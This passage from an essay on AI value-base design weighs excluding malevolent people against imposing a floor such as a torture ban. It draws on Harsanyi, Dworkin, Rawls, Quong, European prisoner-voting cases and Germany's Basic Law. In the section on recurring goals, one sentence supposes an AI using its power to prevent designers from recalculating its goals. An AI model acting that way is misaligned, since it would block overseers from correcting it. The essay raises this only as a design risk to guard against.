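Even this father presumably wants treatment for his toothache and a warm house in winter. The AI might have to discard much of what he wants because his cruel wishes are entangled with his others, but it would still discard less than if it excluded him entirely. This entanglement can make it harder than it sounds to remove only the cruel part of a person.

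### Counting a person, but not the whole personality

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion without any argument about votes. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defended a form of utilitarianism that judges what is good for people by their own "true preferences". These closely resemble an extrapolated volition but also assume a state of mind suited to rational choice.

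Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they were part of what someone truly preferred. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, a person with ill will remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", and the hostile part has no claim to a hearing.

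That supports ignoring Ann's wish about Ben while counting everything else she wants. But Harsanyi's list is too broad. A slave may have good reason to resent his owner, and a rule against resentment would discard both the owner's contempt for him and his wish to see the owner humbled. His wish to be free would still count if the AI could separate it from the resentment.

Harsanyi knew he lacked a precise test. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought people only have to respect each other's legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi said a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

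He also noted that J. J. C. Smart disagreed with him about excluding antisocial preferences. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961), Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant who wrongly believes that other people are in torment and enjoys the thought. Smart preferred this universe to one where the inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it, since the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. Smart held that a sadist's pleasure is good in itself and that sadism is bad because of the suffering of real victims.

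In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. He thought counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence.

One of his examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theatre. To add numbers, suppose five people want the theatre, four want to swim, and two would use neither but admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins five to four. If the two admirers vote for the pool, it wins six to five, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Counting racists' preference that Black patients get less medicine has the opposite effect, because it makes those patients' needs count for less.

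Applying Dworkin's distinction would remove Ann's wish about Ben, but also a mother's wish for her son to be happy and an animal lover's wish to protect cows. Losing such wishes is a serious drawback in a value base that leaves out animals and relies on people to speak up for them. Cederborg's rule would remove fewer such wishes because it keeps those that show concern for the other person's well-being.

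Dworkin also saw that the two kinds of preference can be hard to separate. A white law student's wish for white classmates may depend entirely on contempt for Black people, even though it seems to be about his own education. Legislators can't filter such contempt out of votes, so Dworkin wanted individual rights to block decisions that were likely to rest on external preferences.

In his theory, rights protect people where filtering can't. A floor could do the same for an AI. The AI can keep Ann in its value base, ignore her spite where it can isolate it, and use the floor to protect Ben from the worst results where it can't.

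### Tolerating people who reject equality

A defender of exclusion might reply that Ann has no right to complain about unequal treatment when she wants to treat Ben as less than an equal. John Rawls accepted part of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others don't tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept. Yudkowsky says something similar about the people whose influence his fallback would reduce.

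But Rawls held that others may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security or the institutions of liberty are in danger. Even if the sect's members have no grounds for complaint, the other citizens still need a good enough reason to act. If Ben is already safe, Ann's hypocrisy isn't a reason to take anything from her.

Rawls also thought people who at first rejected equal liberty might come to value it after enjoying it for long enough. This is a reason for a stable democracy to be patient with a sect that rejects equal liberty. It is less reassuring for an AI that will act on people's wishes before they have had time to change, although extrapolating those wishes is supposed to anticipate some of the changes.

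Jonathan Quong developed the idea in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). He calls people "unreasonable" if they reject basic liberal ideas, such as that citizens are free and equal. Quong thinks a liberal state doesn't have to justify its principles to such people, so their objections to equality carry no weight when others choose those principles. They are still citizens, and normally have the same rights and benefits as everyone else, but they have no right to use those freedoms to attack other people's.

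If this were applied to an AI, the designers wouldn't need Ann's consent to ban torture, and her delegate couldn't block the ban. She would keep her say about everything the ban allows. Quong's reasoning may apply to even less of Ann's life than it does to a fascist's, because a fascist rejects equality as a principle, whereas Ann may firmly believe in it and be ashamed of what she wants to do to Ben.

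Carlsmith similarly thinks a liberal society should tolerate peaceful people whose main aim in life is to fill their homes with paperclips, but not sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers. He admits that this isn't neutral between value systems. But a society can forbid the sadists from torturing people and still let them vote.

### What courts accept for prisoners

Democracies take away some people's votes, and judges have had to decide when this goes too far. John Hirst, who brought the 2005 case, is the sort of person a test for malevolence might pick out. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1980, and the court accepted his plea on medical evidence that he had a personality disorder so severe that he was amoral. By 1994 he had served the part of his life sentence meant for punishment, but the Parole Board kept him in prison because it thought he was still dangerous.

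The British government argued that convicted prisoners had forfeited their right to a say in how the country is governed. The European Court of Human Rights replied that voting is a right, not a privilege, and that a modern democracy should presume in favour of inclusion. By the government's own count, Britain's ban applied to about 48,000 prisoners, whose sentences ranged from one day to life. The judges called it a "blunt instrument" because it ignored the gravity of each person's offence and their circumstances. They left room for narrower bans, such as on someone who had seriously abused a public position or threatened the foundations of democracy.

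Seven years later, in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 3)*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a more finely graded law. Franco Scoppola was in prison for murder, attempted murder and other crimes. Apart from certain offences against the state or the courts, which cost people their vote whatever the sentence, Italian law worked like this:

| Prison sentence | Loss of the vote |
|---|---|
| Under three years | None |
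| From three years to less than five | Five years |
| Five years or more, or life | Permanent, but the person can apply to recover it |

The judges accepted the Italian law by sixteen votes to one. It spared people convicted of minor offences and matched the loss to the gravity of the crime. Three years after finishing their sentence, people could apply for rehabilitation and recover the vote if they had shown consistent good conduct. No judge had to consider each prisoner's vote separately, as long as the law itself drew the necessary distinctions.

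This counts against a strict reading of the third premise. Scoppola's vote wasn't going to hurt anyone, and most of his political opinions may have been harmless, yet he lost his vote entirely. The judges allowed governments a wide choice of methods and accepted aims other than preventing harm, such as encouraging respect for the law. Anyone who thinks they were right must accept that a say can be withdrawn for a reason other than preventing harm, at least from people who have committed serious crimes.

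A more recent case shows how much depends on whether judges examine a rule or a person. A man called Hora, who was serving an indeterminate sentence for rape and sexual assault, couldn't vote in the 2019 British election because of the same law that judges had ruled against in Hirst's case. In a 2025 summary, *Judgment concerning the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that it had looked at how the law affected Hora in particular. It found the loss of his vote proportionate, given the seriousness of his crimes and the danger he posed.

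Glas (2025), in *Disenfranchisement and dialogue in Hora v. the United Kingdom*, points out that Hirst and Hora had committed comparably serious offences. She thinks they got different results only because the judges reviewed the law as a whole in Hirst's case and its effect on the individual in Hora's, which she finds hard to reconcile with legal certainty. The changes Britain made between the two cases probably gave the vote to only about 100 of its more than 80,000 prisoners. Graham (2025), in *Hora v the United Kingdom*, adds that the Hora judgment doesn't overrule Hirst. A prisoner serving a short sentence for a less serious crime could still win.

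Ann would have a strong case under either approach. A rule that excluded every malevolent person would also seem indiscriminate, because it would ignore how mild or dangerous each person's wishes were. If judges considered her case individually, they would find that she had committed no crime.

Ann's case also differs from a prisoner's because she would be excluded for an extrapolated wish. Neither Britain nor Italy takes away people's votes because of what they might vote for. A free citizen can vote out of pure hatred, and no official will ask about it. Excluding Ann for her extrapolated wish would be like reading her ballot before deciding whether to let her vote.

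On the other hand, election officials can't count only the decent part of a prisoner's vote, so they can only stop the prisoner from influencing an election by taking away the whole ballot. An AI that could separate Ann's malevolent wishes from her decent ones could exclude only the malevolent ones, so designers who excluded her entirely would need a better justification than a government does.

### Forfeiture and permanent principles in Germany

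Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, contains measures similar to both remedies. Under Article 18, people who abuse certain freedoms, such as speech or assembly, to fight the free democratic order can forfeit those freedoms. Eichstädt (2025), in *Warum eigentlich nicht?*, contrasts forfeiture, which targets an individual, with Germany's better-known bans on parties and associations. Eichstädt connects all these measures with a slogan attributed to the French revolutionary Saint-Just, "no liberty for the enemies of liberty". The German version is milder because it denies such enemies only unconditional freedom.

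Forfeiture under Article 18 of Germany's Basic Law is still much narrower than exclusion from a value base. It requires a judgment by the Federal Constitutional Court. *Zur Verwirkung von Grundrechten nach Art. 18 GG* (2019), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), describes the procedure. The court decides which of the listed freedoms a person loses and to what extent. It can also suspend the person's right to vote, but nobody forfeits their human dignity.

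The loss need not be permanent either. Under its governing statute, the *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetz*, the court can after two years lift all or part of a forfeiture or shorten it. If it refuses, the person can ask again a year later.

Between 1949 and 2024, Germany's federal government applied for forfeiture of rights against four people: Otto Ernst Remer, a leader of a neo-Nazi party, in 1952; Gerhard Frey, the publisher of a far-right newspaper, in 1969; and the neo-Nazis Thomas Dienel and Heinz Reisz in 1992. The court rejected all four applications, so no one lost their rights this way. The threat may still have deterred some people, and Germany could also rely on criminal law and party bans.

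Article 79(3) works more like a floor. It prohibits any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy, however large the majority in favour. Nobody has to identify the citizens who would like to abolish these principles, and those citizens keep their right to vote.

Judges still have to work out what such a principle forbids. In 2004, the Constitutional Court considered an amendment that allowed the police to bug private homes. The majority upheld it by interpreting it narrowly, while two judges thought it breached Article 79(3). People who agreed on a floor against torture could similarly disagree about whether it forbids solitary confinement.

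### Elections recur, but an AI's goals may be set once

These legal examples depend on the exclusion being reversible. The British ban ends on release, and Hirst left prison in 2004. Scoppola could apply to recover his vote, and the judges gave this as a reason for accepting Italy's law. But if designers set an AI's goals permanently, anyone they exclude could stay excluded for as long as the AI lasts. Spiteful behaviour varies with people's circumstances, so some of those excluded might stop wanting to hurt anyone within a few years.

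Permanence also makes including people more dangerous. Voters who elect a cruel government may be able to remove it at the next election, but if an AI permanently adopted Ann's wish, Ben might never escape it. Permanence therefore strengthens both the objections to exclusion and the case for protecting Ben, so it can't settle the conflict between them on its own.

The designers could try to make the AI more like a democracy by having it recalculate its goals every ten years. They could then restore people they had excluded by mistake. But spiteful people would also have another chance to get their way, and the designers would need to stop the AI from using its power to prevent the next recalculation.

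### Whether a floor is exclusion by another name

A floor also denies people what they want. Suppose Victor wants only for Ben to be in agony. If the floor forbids this, Victor doesn't care which of the remaining outcomes the AI chooses, so his delegate has nothing to bargain for. Victor could complain that the designers included him in the process but ruled out the only outcome he wanted.

| Person | What exclusion takes | What a floor takes |
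|---|---|---|
| Ann, who has one spiteful wish among many | Her whole say | The chance to have Ben tortured |
| Victor, who wants only Ben's agony | His whole say | The only thing he wants |

For Victor, then, the AI makes the same choice under either remedy. But if the AI had misread him and he did want something harmless, that wish would count under a floor but not under exclusion. A floor would also protect him if Ben's family wanted to torture him in revenge, whereas exclusion alone would leave him relying on other people's mercy.

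A real Victor is hard to imagine, because nearly everyone wants food, warmth and relief from pain. But some people may care so much about a forbidden wish that everything else seems trivial to them. A floor would deny them most of what they value while denying their neighbours almost nothing.

The fact that a floor is general and names nobody is not enough to show that it treats people as equals, because general rules can be deeply unfair. Anatole France joked in *The Red Lily* (1894) that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Some American states used literacy tests that didn't mention race to stop Black citizens from voting. An exclusion rule can also be just as general as a floor, if it applies to every malevolent person.

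Generality still has some value, because a general rule makes it harder for the designers to target a personal enemy and exempt themselves. A ban on torture, for example, stops them from torturing even people who have wronged them. By contrast, designers who consider themselves decent can write an exclusion rule and expect it never to exclude them.

The more important question is whether a rule takes away something others owe the person. France's joke works because poor people need somewhere to sleep and have a reasonable claim to it. Victor has no such claim to Ben's agony. Rawls wrote that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, and Harsanyi would not count Victor's malice. If they are right, the floor denies Victor everything he wants without taking away anything others owe him. Excluding Ann takes away her say about her own life, which others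 do owe her if the second premise is true.

A utilitarian who counts every preference, including cruel ones, wouldn't accept this answer. They would weigh Victor's frustration against Ben's agony like any other loss. If billions of people shared Victor's wish, their combined frustration might outweigh Ben's agony.

The reply to Victor works for a ban on torture, but not for everything designers might put in a floor. Suppose they also banned blasphemy. The ban would name nobody, and most people might hardly notice it, but it could rule out most of what a religious minority lived for if the majority considered their worship blasphemous. Unlike Victor, the minority would lose something they had a claim to, and keeping their place in the value base would do little to make up for it.
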